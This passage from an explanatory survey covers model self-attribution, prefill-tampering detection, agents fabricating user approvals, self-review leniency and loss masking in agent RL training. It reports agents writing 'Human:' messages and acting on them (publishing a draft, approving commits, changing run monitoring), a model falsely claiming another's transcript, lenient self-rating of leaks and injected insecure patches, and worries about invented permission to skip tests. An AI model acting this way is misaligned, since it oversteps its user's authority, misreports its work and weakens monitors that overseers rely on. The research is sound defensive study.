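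Newer models are much better at identifying who wrote a text from its style. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models identified which of the ten had written a text about 10% of the time, no better than chance. Their accuracy on a simpler yes-or-no question looked high mainly because they usually answered no. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

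They rarely named the exact model. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Readers seem to learn a model's style from examples in their training data, and few examples exist for a new model. Style can also mislead readers about the company. All three attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 to Claude. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which Anthropic has accused of training on Claude's output. An agent that recognizes Claude's style in a passage therefore hasn't established that Claude wrote it, let alone during the current run.

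A model's activations may contain more information about who wrote a text than its answers show. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It separated each model's own news summaries from human ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when given only the summary. Because the comparison was with human text, the classifier may have detected AI writing in general rather than the model's own.

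Perplexity did almost as well as the classifier when the model's context also included the prompt that had produced the summary. Without the prompt, it was no better than guessing for the three Llama models. For Ministral 3 8B the AUROC was 0.32, which means the human summaries usually had lower perplexity than the model's own. Long agent runs could have the same problem. Compaction, or a harness that clears old tool results, may remove the text that made the model's earlier sentences likely, and those sentences can then have high perplexity even though the model wrote them.

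### Planted preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice tampering in their own turns, which judgments about standalone texts don't show. They used trivial preferences because a model might reject harmful planted text without noticing that it was planted. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and asked each in seven wordings. They kept the questions that a given model always answered the same way, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

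They then planted text in the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. The text favored the other option, and in the main tests the model under study had written it when told to argue for that option. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its text, and demanded an immediate answer.

| Where the text was planted | Opus 4.5 flagged it | Opus 4.5 flagged a closer imitation |
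|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

For the closer imitation, Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the planted text five of the model's ordinary answers as style examples. Opus 4.5 never flagged its own unaltered text, so every flag it raised in these tests was correct. But it missed most of the planted text, and nearly all of it when the writer had the five examples.

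These rates depend on how one asks. When Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning rose to 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on planted and genuine text, so 50% is chance. Some of this success was an artefact of the set-up. Anthropic's interface didn't let the researchers write into the model's hidden reasoning, so they put the planted reasoning in the visible reply under a thinking tag. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged planted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mostly this tag.

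Wang and colleagues also recorded resistance, meaning that the model moved away from the planted position. Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of the time with planted reasoning. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance correlated at only 0.08. When the planted text was at the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases. When the planted text was in an earlier reply, the model resisted without flagging anything in 28% of cases.

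Detection and resistance depend on different cues. When another model reworded the planted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose 4.7-fold, but resistance barely changed. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose 32-fold and the odds of detection only 1.7-fold. A model that abandons a planted argument may therefore disagree with it without recognising that it was planted.

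Results on ethical and safety questions support this. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the planted reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting it fell to 53%. It tended to object to the question or treat the planted text as its own mistake. In one case, it apologized for a planted claim that waking a niece for school was immoral, and said it had been "overthinking it". This may be good enough for an agent that has to correct errors, but an investigator who trusted the apology would blame the model for text it didn't write.

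### Agent transcripts

Wang and colleagues also tested models on longer agent transcripts. In one set, earlier assistant turns contained seriously harmful actions, such as stealing a model's weights or sabotaging research. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 classified those turns as not its own. However, the researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so they could not measure how often it would classify its own harmful turns the same way.

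The tests on harmless tasks used genuine transcripts. Six models fixed software bugs, carried out office tasks and chatted with simulated users, then judged their own transcripts and other models'. The results varied with the kind of task and the wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the software tasks and was close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did well on chats and badly on software. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy rose from 54% to 86% when the question included an explanation of how prefills work and what to look for.

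Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the agent had solved the problem. When shown a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The testing software accidentally added another clue. When it reloaded saved conversations, it appended a tag containing an encoded message identifier to GPT-5.2's turns. People reading the transcript on screen couldn't see the tag, but the models received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as its reason for disowning a turn, and removing it changed how the model attributed chats by 24 percentage points. Opus 4.5 was right only about the tag itself, which the testing software had added and no model had sampled. The tag was no evidence about who wrote the rest of the turn.

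Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on the same 198 conversations, each with one assistant reply replaced. The tested models had not written the original replies either, so the task was about consistency within a conversation. Opus 4.6 was best at rating how likely a reply was to have come from a different source, with an AUROC of 0.80, while three older GPT models scored below 0.5. But Opus 4.6 was poor at identifying which sentences were foreign, scoring 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers just asked models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned tampering.

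### What recognition could be used for

Some of these limits would remain no matter how good models became. Let p(x) be the probability that the model would write passage x at a given point, and q(x) the probability that some other writer would. Seeing x multiplies the odds that the model wrote it by p(x)/q(x). For a close imitation, this ratio is near 1. If another copy of the same model sampled the passage from the same context, the ratio is exactly 1, so the text gives no evidence about which copy wrote it.

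The ratio is also close to 1 for copied facts. In the final call of the invoice run, the model was almost certain to write 9902 because the number was in its summary. Anyone else filling in the call from that summary would have written the same digits.

Recognition would also fail if someone changed 9902 to 5518 in the summary after compaction. With the email gone, nothing in the context makes one four-digit number more likely than another. Each has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, or a surprise of 9.2 nats, so the forged number would be no more surprising than the real one. The model could easily detect the change while the email was still in its context, but simply comparing the two numbers would work as well.

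Cruder interference is a more promising target, such as when an attacker begins the model's answer with a few words agreeing to a harmful request, hoping that the model will carry on. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's reaction to text it didn't write could help defend against this. False alarms would be a bigger concern than missed attacks, which would leave the model no worse off than it is now as long as developers keep their other defenses. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance about planted text, it detected and resisted more of it, but in one condition it also moved away from its own earlier reply 12% of the time, up from 1%.

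It isn't known whether the entropy signal persists in an ordinary agent run. G. and Lindsey used simple questions and models far less capable than frontier models, and they did not test contexts in which a model's own text alternates with tool results and files. A long, unpredictable file might raise entropy and hide the effect, or the effect might return as soon as the model's next turn begins. An experiment could test this by replacing the reasoning between two tool calls with another model's version, keeping the tool results unchanged, and measuring the entropy of the model's next step.

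Outside researchers can no longer run all of these tests on the newest closed models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, rejects prefills. Wang and colleagues recommend that AI companies measure prefill awareness themselves before releasing a model.

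## What goes wrong when authorship is mistaken or assumed

Tests of prefill awareness measure whether a model notices words in its own turn that someone else wrote. Users of coding agents have encountered the reverse mistake, in which the model attributes a line it wrote to the user. Identifying the author correctly brings a different problem, because models tend to judge their own work too kindly.

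### Instructions that no user sent

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code in January to preview an article he was writing and list its five worst errors. Claude found five real errors, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied that the message had come from him.

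Dwyer habitually ran coding agents with their permission prompts switched off, so the deployment followed from the invented instruction without a request for his approval. In a second, less damaging case, Claude searched for cheap flights, missed some routes, and asked whether to run the search again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing that this was enough and that he would check the missing routes by hand.

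*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes similar cases from other users. In one, from Reddit, Claude wrote an instruction to tear down a machine with an H100, an expensive AI chip, and attributed it to the user. In another, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

In April 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, described the same behavior in agents monitoring training runs on their own. Between checks, Claude would write itself a message that began with "Human:" and act on it, sometimes by changing how it monitored the run. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A commenter had seen Opus 4.6 ask whether to commit some changes and update the project's instruction file. After a notice arrived that a background agent had finished, Claude wrote the user's reply itself, approving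 both steps and choosing a new default setting for the experiments. The commenter stopped it after it had read one file.

A model that has read many dialogues can predict fairly well how a user will answer when asked to approve a commit. Suppose users approve 80% of the commits that Claude proposes. If this user types "yes", they almost certainly approve, but if the model sampled the "yes" itself, the probability stays at 80%, because the sample contains no new information about the user's decision. Even a 99% chance that the user would approve would not give the agent permission to commit.

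Another commenter on the LessWrong post worried that a model could write a message in which the user allows it to skip a difficult test case, so that cheating would no longer appear to conflict with obedience. None of the reported cases shows a model doing this. But training could strengthen the habit if it rewarded runs in which invented permission led to a higher score.

### Harness fault or imitation by the model

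Dwyer first thought the harness, Claude Code, was mislabelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude was so sure he had sent them. The other explanation is that the model generates text resembling a user turn inside its own turn, and the harness correctly labels it as the assistant's. The word "Human" and a colon are ordinary text, so they don't necessarily stop sampling as a real end-of-turn token would.

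An investigator could largely settle this by comparing a log of the token IDs the model sampled with the next prompt the harness sent.

| What happened | Are the tokens in the agent's sampling log? | Tag in the next prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model imitated a user message | Yes | Assistant |
| The harness relabelled the model's output | Yes | User |
| The harness inserted a message of its own | No | User |
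| The user typed the message | No | User |

The sampling log alone doesn't separate the first two cases, since the model sampled the words in both. Even with both columns, distinguishing an inserted message from a typed one requires a record of keyboard input. If a subagent wrote the line, the tokens would be in the subagent's log, which matters for Dwyer's case because he suspected that Claude had begun using subagents more.

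Claude's insistence that Dwyer had sent the message is weak evidence for a harness fault. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh tags, so a model could be just as confident that the user wrote a message that only sounds like the user's, even if it is correctly tagged. In the commenter's case, Claude readily agreed that the message wasn't the user's once the user said so. Both answers probably reflect what seemed plausible from the conversation at the time, and neither lets an investigator see the tags.

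After readers responded to his second article, Dwyer became less sure of his explanation. Some had seen similar behavior with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and a fault confined to Claude Code could not explain those cases. The behavior also seemed more common when a conversation was close to the context window limit. A model may keep track of roles less well in a long context, but the harness also intervenes more there, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary, so either could be the cause.

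Staff at the company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, confirmed one incident in which both things went wrong together. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a report on Cursor's forum, describes a session with Opus 4.7 in May 2026. The agent had offered its user options A, B and C. The user sent nothing, but a message choosing B appeared, with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around real requests, and the agent acted on it.

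The staff found that Cursor's software was adding its own message, with a notice that the model's reply had been interrupted and an instruction to continue, even when the reply was complete. The model was also reproducing the tags from its prompt in its output, where they could be mistaken for a user's message. Together the two faults produced a loop of expensive requests. The first may well have made the second more likely, because the user's choice is a natural continuation when a model has just offered three options and must keep writing.

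The inserted message could also cause trouble by itself. In *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, another forum thread, staff confirmed that the hidden text made the model start a new turn after it had finished. The model was responding to a message that really was in its context, so retraining it to recognize its own words would not have helped.

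### Changes to the software

Anthropic has corrected errors on the harness side too. It reported in a June 2026 release note that Claude Code had been treating scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other services) as keyboard input. Claude Code now treats them as task notifications, and they can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where a classifier checks actions in place of most permission prompts.

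A month later, Anthropic changed the notices that Claude receives about background tasks. They now state that no human input has occurred, to prevent the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This matches the commenter's case, in which the invented approval came right after such a notice. The June change is stronger because the software can enforce it however the model interprets the transcript. The July change works only if the added sentence affects the model's behavior, although Laddha and colleagues found that models often give more weight to a written statement about a source than to the tag.

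In the histories of 88 Claude Code threads, *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) counted 17,305 entries with the user role. A person could plausibly have typed only 13.3% of them. Most of the rest were tool results, or templates and reminders that Claude Code wrote.

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, noted in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation, directly after a user turn. A harness could put some of its own notes there instead of under the user's name. But the system role carries more authority than the user's, which makes it a bad place for text from add-ons. Claude Code has small extensions called "mods" that attach text to a prompt. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) moved this text out of system messages and back into the user's turn. Claude can write mods itself, so a program that the model wrote could add words to the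 user's message.

A separate release five days later protects users' answers in Cowork, another Anthropic product that runs Claude as an agent. When Claude asks the user a question in a Cowork cloud session, a script that runs after the tool call can no longer replace the user's reply. In the invoice run, such a script could have changed the user's "no" to "yes, pay 9902" even if neither the model nor the user made a mistake.

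It isn't clear how often current models still write themselves instructions. The reported cases don't include a rate, and the latest one that names a model involves Opus 4.7, which has since been followed by several newer models. According to the last staff reply in the Cursor thread, the inserted continuations had become much rarer in newer versions, but the company was still working on the imitated user messages.

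### Judging an action from the turn that contains it

Developers often ask an agent to check its own work, such as a code change before it is merged. The easiest way is to add a follow-up question to the conversation, which also saves computation because the software can reuse what it has stored for the text so far. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models reviewing their work this way are more lenient than when they review the same work in a fresh conversation.

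The tests covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In the baseline condition, the user presented a piece of code or another action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the second condition, the action was in an earlier assistant turn and the user then asked about it. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

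In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. AUROC here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. It was 0.99 when models saw their own patches in a fresh conversation, but fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

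The AUROC fell because the scores of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. General optimism would not have had this effect, since adding a point to every score leaves their order unchanged. Nor were the models unable to detect their mistakes, since they caught them in the baseline, which used a fresh conversation.

Khullar and colleagues next used code with planted comments that appeared to come from a project maintainer and asked for insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. An injection that the model follows while writing code is therefore more likely to pass the model's own review.

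In a simulated company where an agent could email confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the email itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

### Why "you wrote this" changes so little

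Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch barely changed how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a user turn and either said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across the three conditions.

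Moving the patch to the assistant's turn had a much larger effect, but mainly when the model had written the patch itself. When the researchers placed patches by GPT-5 in Claude Sonnet 4's own turns and had it rate them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across many pairs of models, the bias was strongest when the writer and the rater were the same model. So position can't be the whole explanation, at least for code. Khullar and colleagues think that models recognize their own answers in some way, and that having produced an answer works like a commitment to it, but they did not identify the mechanism.

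Telling a model "you wrote this" may only add a claim to the prompt, leaving the model with the task of reviewing something a user submitted. A patch in the model's own turn continues work the model was already doing, in words it would have been likely to choose, so defending the patch, or at least not attacking it, may be the more natural continuation. This would fit the lower entropy that G. and Lindsey measured on models' own text, though nobody has connected the two experimentally.

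Kumaran and colleagues got a different result by changing the wording. Their model stopped favoring an earlier answer when they told it that another model had produced it. The findings are compatible, because Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author only for patches in a user turn. They did not test whether "another model wrote this" would make a model stricter about a patch in its own turn. That would be an easy remedy if it worked, but it would require lying to the model.

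In other settings, position alone did affect the ratings. They shifted even in a set of 200 scenarios, about half of them phishing or scam emails, that contained only actions the tested models had not taken. The evidence for code is the most informative because tests showed which patches were good. However, all of these tasks were short, and Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent runs or the effects of compaction.

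Developers can easily miss the problem if they test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples. In the patch test, they would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 and then deployed a monitor that scored 0.89 on its own work. The bias also matters to fears that a scheming model might cover for copies of itself, because, as Khullar and colleagues point out, a model's leniency towards its own actions can look like collusion when no scheme exists.

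The suggested remedy is to move the transcript and the action into a new conversation for review. In the invoice run, the reviewer would see pay(1240, 9902) alongside the order record as a proposal from elsewhere, and might notice that the record contains no account. After compaction, the harness would also have to supply the original email from its own storage.

### When a model's own reasoning helps

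An agent that distrusted everything it had written would be worse off, as an experiment with two small open-weight models shows. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B archive log files. The models were not allowed to move or delete locked files. From time to time a background job locked or unlocked one file and named it, but the model had to work out from the history whether the file was now locked.

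Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts for each model and varied only the text before the next command. They counted how many of the model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| The model's reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
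| A correct table of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
| The model's reasoning about this episode | 6% | 4% |

The percentages come from small samples. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 3 of 52 attempts when given its own reasoning about the episode, and in 23 of 28 when given reasoning from another episode. The second rate is so high partly because the model made fewer attempts; it broke the rule about as many times as it did without reasoning.

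The comparison with the reasoning from the other episode shows that relevant content matters and that extra tokens alone don't help. The model wrote both texts, and they differed in whether they described the files at hand, so the drop from 49% to 6% isn't evidence of a benefit from authorship.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested how far the model relies on that content. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and had Qwen3-8B reason about each. The model never moved the locked file when it used the reasoning it had written for the locked history. When they gave it its reasoning for the unlocked history instead, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, even though the history it was shown stated that the file was locked. With the reasoning held fixed, switching the history changed the move in at most two pairs.

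Isolating the effect of authorship would require another model to write equally good reasoning about the same history. If Qwen3-8B followed that reasoning as closely as its own, authorship would make no difference. Forged reasoning succeeded in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, which suggests that a good imitation would work, at least if it had the right style. The correct table doesn't answer the question because it was written in a different form and also left out any conclusion about what to do next. That omission seems to matter, since editing only the statements about locks in the model's reasoning changed its move in just one pair.

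The model's readiness to build on earlier text may explain both the good commands here and the lenient reviews of patches. Following earlier reasoning prevents mistakes when that reasoning is sound, but when the earlier text is a bad patch, the model needs to go back to the evidence, which is easier in a fresh conversation.

Old reasoning also goes out of date. In one test, the model's notes correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it couldn't. When it could see its notes but reasoned again before the command, it moved the file in 21. For a model that reasoned at every step, keeping earlier reasoning in the context made little difference in episodes of eight turns. Over sixteen turns, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

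Deployed agents can perform worse when this record disappears. Anthropic describes a fault in Claude Code that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The invoice agent's summary from step 7 usefully records that the email gave the account as 9902. If the supplier later sent a correction, the agent would have to reason about the new message before paying, because its own note would still contain the old number.

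## How training separates sampled tokens from tool output

A deployed agent can misjudge who wrote a line and keep working, but that mistake is less tolerable in reinforcement learning. Training adjusts a model according to the model's own choices, so the software must identify exactly which tokens the model chose. It records them in a loss mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which tokens to learn from.

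### Why tool output has no place in the update

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software makes the tokens of good attempts more likely and those of bad attempts less likely. Each update changes the model slightly, so the version that generated an attempt (the old policy) can differ from the version in training (the new policy). A probability ratio corrects for the difference.

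Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. With mₜ for the mask, their objective for an attempt y at a question x is

J = E[ (1 / Σ mₜ) · Σ mₜ · min( rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

rₜ = πnew(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / πold(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

E averages over attempts, and the sums run over all the tokens in an attempt. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and ε is 0.2. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the new one gives it 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. The clip function caps the ratio at 1 + ε, or 1.2, so when the advantage is positive, raising that token's probability further doesn't increase the objective.

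This correction makes sense because the model's probabilities decided which tokens appeared. The probability of a whole run is the product of one factor per token. For a sampled token, the factor is the model's probability. For a token in an email, it is the probability that the email tool would return that token, and training doesn't change that probability. Dividing the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one cancels the email's factors, so the correct ratio for each email token is 1.

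A program can still compute rₜ for the email, because a language model gives a probability to any text. Say the old policy gave the digits 9902 a probability of 0.0001 and the new one gives them 0.0002. The ratio would be 2, even though the update had no effect on the sender's account number. Without a mask, the objective would also train the model to give the email a higher probability if the payment succeeded and a lower one if it failed.

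Masked tokens stay in the context. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, excludes query results from the ratio and the loss but keeps them visible to later steps. The model therefore still learns how to respond to tool output.

The mask doesn't remove every problem that tool output causes. In the main algorithm Jin and colleagues used, the advantages depend on a second network, which estimates at each token how well the run will end. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the context grows one token at a time within a reply but by a whole block of tool output between replies. It argues that this adds noise to the estimates even when the loss skips that block.

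### Building the mask as the run proceeds

The software can get the mask exactly right if it records each token's producer at the moment the token arrives. Hugging Face describes the loop in its analysis of May 2026:

1. The model samples token IDs until it ends its turn. The software appends them to a buffer, with a 1 in the mask for each.
2. The software decodes a copy of those IDs into text and parses it to see whether it contains a tool call.
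3. If it does, the software runs the tool.
4. The software tokenizes the result, together with the role tags around it, and appends these tokens with a 0 for each.
5. The model receives the buffer as IDs and samples its next turn.

The software uses the parsed copy only to find out which tool to run, then discards it. This is the token-in, token-out rule, which Hugging Face summarizes as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded".

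For steps 1 to 5 of the invoice run, the mask looks like this:

| Tokens | Producer | mₜ |
|---|---|---|
| System text and tool descriptions | Harness | 0 |
| The request to pay the invoice | User | 0 |
| Tag that opens the assistant's turn | Harness | 0 |
| Reasoning about the inbox, the call to the email tool and the token that ends the turn | Model | 1 |
| Tags around the email | Harness | 0 |
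| The email, including $1,240 and 9902 | Email tool | 0 |
| Tag that opens the next assistant turn | Harness | 0 |
| The call to look up the order and the token that ends the turn | Model | 1 |

The digits 9902 get a mask value of 0 in the email but a 1 in the later call pay(1240, 9902), because the model sampled them there. The mask records who produced each token, not where its content came from. If a grammar forced the brackets in that call, they should get a 0, since the model had no choice to learn from.

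Each sampled token comes from a particular version of the model. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, can update the weights while long runs are still in progress, so a single run may contain tokens from several versions. Miles measures how out of date a group of runs is by the oldest version that contributed to it.

### From search results to a common practice

Jin and colleagues compared training with and without the mask. On seven question-answering datasets, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 30.3% with it and 26.2% without. *R1-Searcher* (2025), from the same month, also masked retrieved documents. Two months later, *ZeroSearch* (2025) reported a smaller benefit for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without.

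Masking soon became the default for agents, and later systems applied it to more than search results. *A²FM* (2025), which cites Search-R1 for its masking, sometimes inserts a tag at the start of the response to force its model to answer directly, reason or use tools. The tag is a prefill, so the mask excludes it too.

The original definition, in Search-R1, sets the mask to 1 for text the model generated and 0 for retrieved text. When the model neither searches nor answers, the software adds a first-person line, "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The definition doesn't cover this line, because the model didn't generate it and the search engine didn't return it. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the mask to 1 if and only if the policy sampled the token.

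In *SSRL* (2025), the model has no search engine and writes the "search results" itself from memory. Because the model sampled those tokens, they would normally be included in the loss, but masking them still improved performance. Part of the benefit of masking in the other experiments may therefore have come from not training on long passages of facts, regardless of who wrote them.

### What decoding and re-encoding lose

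Hugging Face explains that a training loop loses both the boundaries between turns and the original tokens if it takes the obvious approach of storing the conversation as messages, rendering them to text at every turn and tokenizing everything at the end.

The trainer receives one long sequence, so the boundaries between sampled tokens and tool output are lost. To rebuild the mask, the trainer has to find the role tags, which differ between model families, and identify the tokens between them.

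The tokens change because decoding is many-to-one. A model can produce "hello" as the single token [hello] or as [he][llo], and both decode to the same text. A tokenizer always turns that text into the same sequence, usually [hello], but a sampler can draw any sequence to which the model gives some probability. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this change, called retokenization drift, in which a model samples "having" as [h][aving] and the tokenizer later returns [hav][ing]. The trainer would then compute the ratio for two tokens that the model never chose.

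Parsers and templates can change the text as well. According to Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), one parser turned "false" in a tool call into a Boolean value, which came back in the next prompt as "False". A repair function in a coding agent changed the tool name "Bash" to "bash". Yang and colleagues encountered a template that deletes reasoning from before the last user message. Their harness delivered terminal output as user messages, so each command's result could make the template delete the reasoning that led to the command.

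*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* measures how far a training update moves when the tokens change but the text doesn't. Dong and Qin (2026) computed one update from a batch of a small model's answers to addition problems, and a second from the same answers with one token in each split in two. The splits changed about one token in 25 and moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of answers would have. Splitting an early token moved the update farther than splitting a late one.

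Real drift is much rarer. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded the outputs of four models, at most 5.2% of outputs and 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. In a separate experiment, they split a tenth of the tokens and trained models to completion. The models trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, and the average difference was 1.6 percentage points in their favor. The 95% interval, from −1.2 to 3.8, includes zero, so there may be no average effect.

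These outputs were single answers to mathematics problems. Agents' outputs may drift more because their tool calls pass through parsers. Parsing and rewriting changed the text of all nine tool calls that Dong and Qin constructed.

### Restoring the right tokens

Several training systems now avoid drift by keeping the token IDs. *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes them through the whole pipeline and tokenizes only new messages. *Polar* (2026) works with existing harnesses and copies the sampled tokens from the inference server's responses.

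He and colleagues warn that restoring the IDs afterwards can introduce a different error. Suppose the model samples [h][aving], but the harness sends text, so the next prompt contains [hav][ing]. If the trainer puts [h][aving] back, the earlier turn is correct, but the trainer computes the next turn's probabilities as if the model had read [h][aving], when it had actually read [hav][ing]. The rule therefore has to cover the model's input tokens as well as its output tokens.

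Yang and colleagues report that 0.0000% of the tokens carrying loss had drifted. When a turn comes back with different tokens but the same text, their software keeps the sampled tokens, so every token in the loss is one the model sampled. The figure covers only those tokens, and some of the context before them may still differ from what the model read.

He and colleagues are stricter and join two turns only if the IDs match exactly. Otherwise they start a new training sequence. In their coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sequence, and the average attempt was split into 2.4 sequences, partly because harnesses also start subagents and summarize.

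Splitting an attempt into several sequences can distort the rewards. Suppose one attempt scores 1 and another scores 0, so the average is 1/2. If the successful attempt breaks into three sequences that each inherit its score, the average over sequences is 3/4. The success then scores only 1/4 above average instead of 1/2, and the difference may result only from how the tokenizer split a word. He and colleagues recommend averaging over whole attempts.

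The probabilities can be wrong even when the token IDs are correct. T1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only 8 of 256 subnetworks per layer. Small numerical differences can make the training software choose different subnetworks from the original ones, so Yang and colleagues recorded the original choices and replayed them in training. This and the work on token IDs together reduced the average gap between the two log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013, but they don't report how much each contributed.

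### One test for all templates, or a renderer for each

Under the token-in, token-out rule, the software still needs the template to wrap each tool result in the right tags. Hugging Face's method renders an invented conversation twice, once ending with a tool call and once with a tool result added. It then subtracts the first version from the second and appends what remains to the buffer.

The subtraction works only if the first version is an exact prefix of the second. Hugging Face calls this prefix preservation and tested 19 model families for it. Only Qwen3 failed, because its template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call when nothing follows the call, then removes the block once a result is added. The fix was to change one line of the template so that the block stays.

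Prime Intellect had tried a similar method and abandoned it. A template's output may depend on the whole conversation, so a tool result rendered after an invented message can get different tags than it would in the real conversation. Some templates stopped with an error, while others returned plausible but wrong tokens. The company instead wrote a renderer for each model family, a program that implements the family's format and extends a conversation only when it can do so safely. The renderer can also label each token with the message it came from, which is more informative than a mask.

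The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Prime Intellect quotes an error about a missing user query, which arose when its invented conversation contained no user message, but Hugging Face's contains one. They also differ on replies that hit a length limit. Hugging Face considers them harmless because the run ends there. But if only that reply has run out of space and the run continues, the turn needs a closing token, which Prime Intellect's renderers add with a mask of 0.

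The short test seems sufficient for a team that controls its inference server and uses an ordinary tool loop, provided the team also runs it on realistic conversations. Hugging Face agrees that a renderer may be the only option when a server accepts messages but not token IDs.

Neither method helps unless the software can match a new request to the stored history it continues. Miles compares the messages a harness sends back with its own stored messages. Its loosest setting ignores tool calls and compares only roles and visible text. A turn that contains only a tool call often has no visible text, so two turns with different calls can count as the same. The training data may then show the agent making a call it never made in that run.

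### Training across rewritten history

Compaction deliberately changes the history. By step 8 of the invoice run, the email and the model's first calls are no longer in the context, so no single sequence contains every token the model sampled together with the context it was sampled in. Deleting old reasoning has the same effect.

Hugging Face's advice to count everything up to and including a summary as prompt works for any rewriting of the history. The trainer finds the last rewrite, sets the mask to 0 up to that point, and treats the rest as an ordinary run. The drawback is that a long run with regular summaries may have only a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. In the invoice run, only the final payment call would count. If 9902 turned out to belong to a fraudster, training could make that call less likely, but it couldn't do the same for the summary that had presented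 the number as the supplier's.

A trainer can treat the parts of a run before and after a rewrite separately, because the model sampled each part from a definite context. Hugging Face says that the objective is undefined across a rewrite, which is true if the run is treated as one continuous sequence. *CompactionRL* (2026) splits a run at each compaction and trains on all the parts, including the summaries, with the final reward shared between them. The tokens of the invoice summary would get a 1 in the part where the model wrote them and a 0 in the next part, where they are input.

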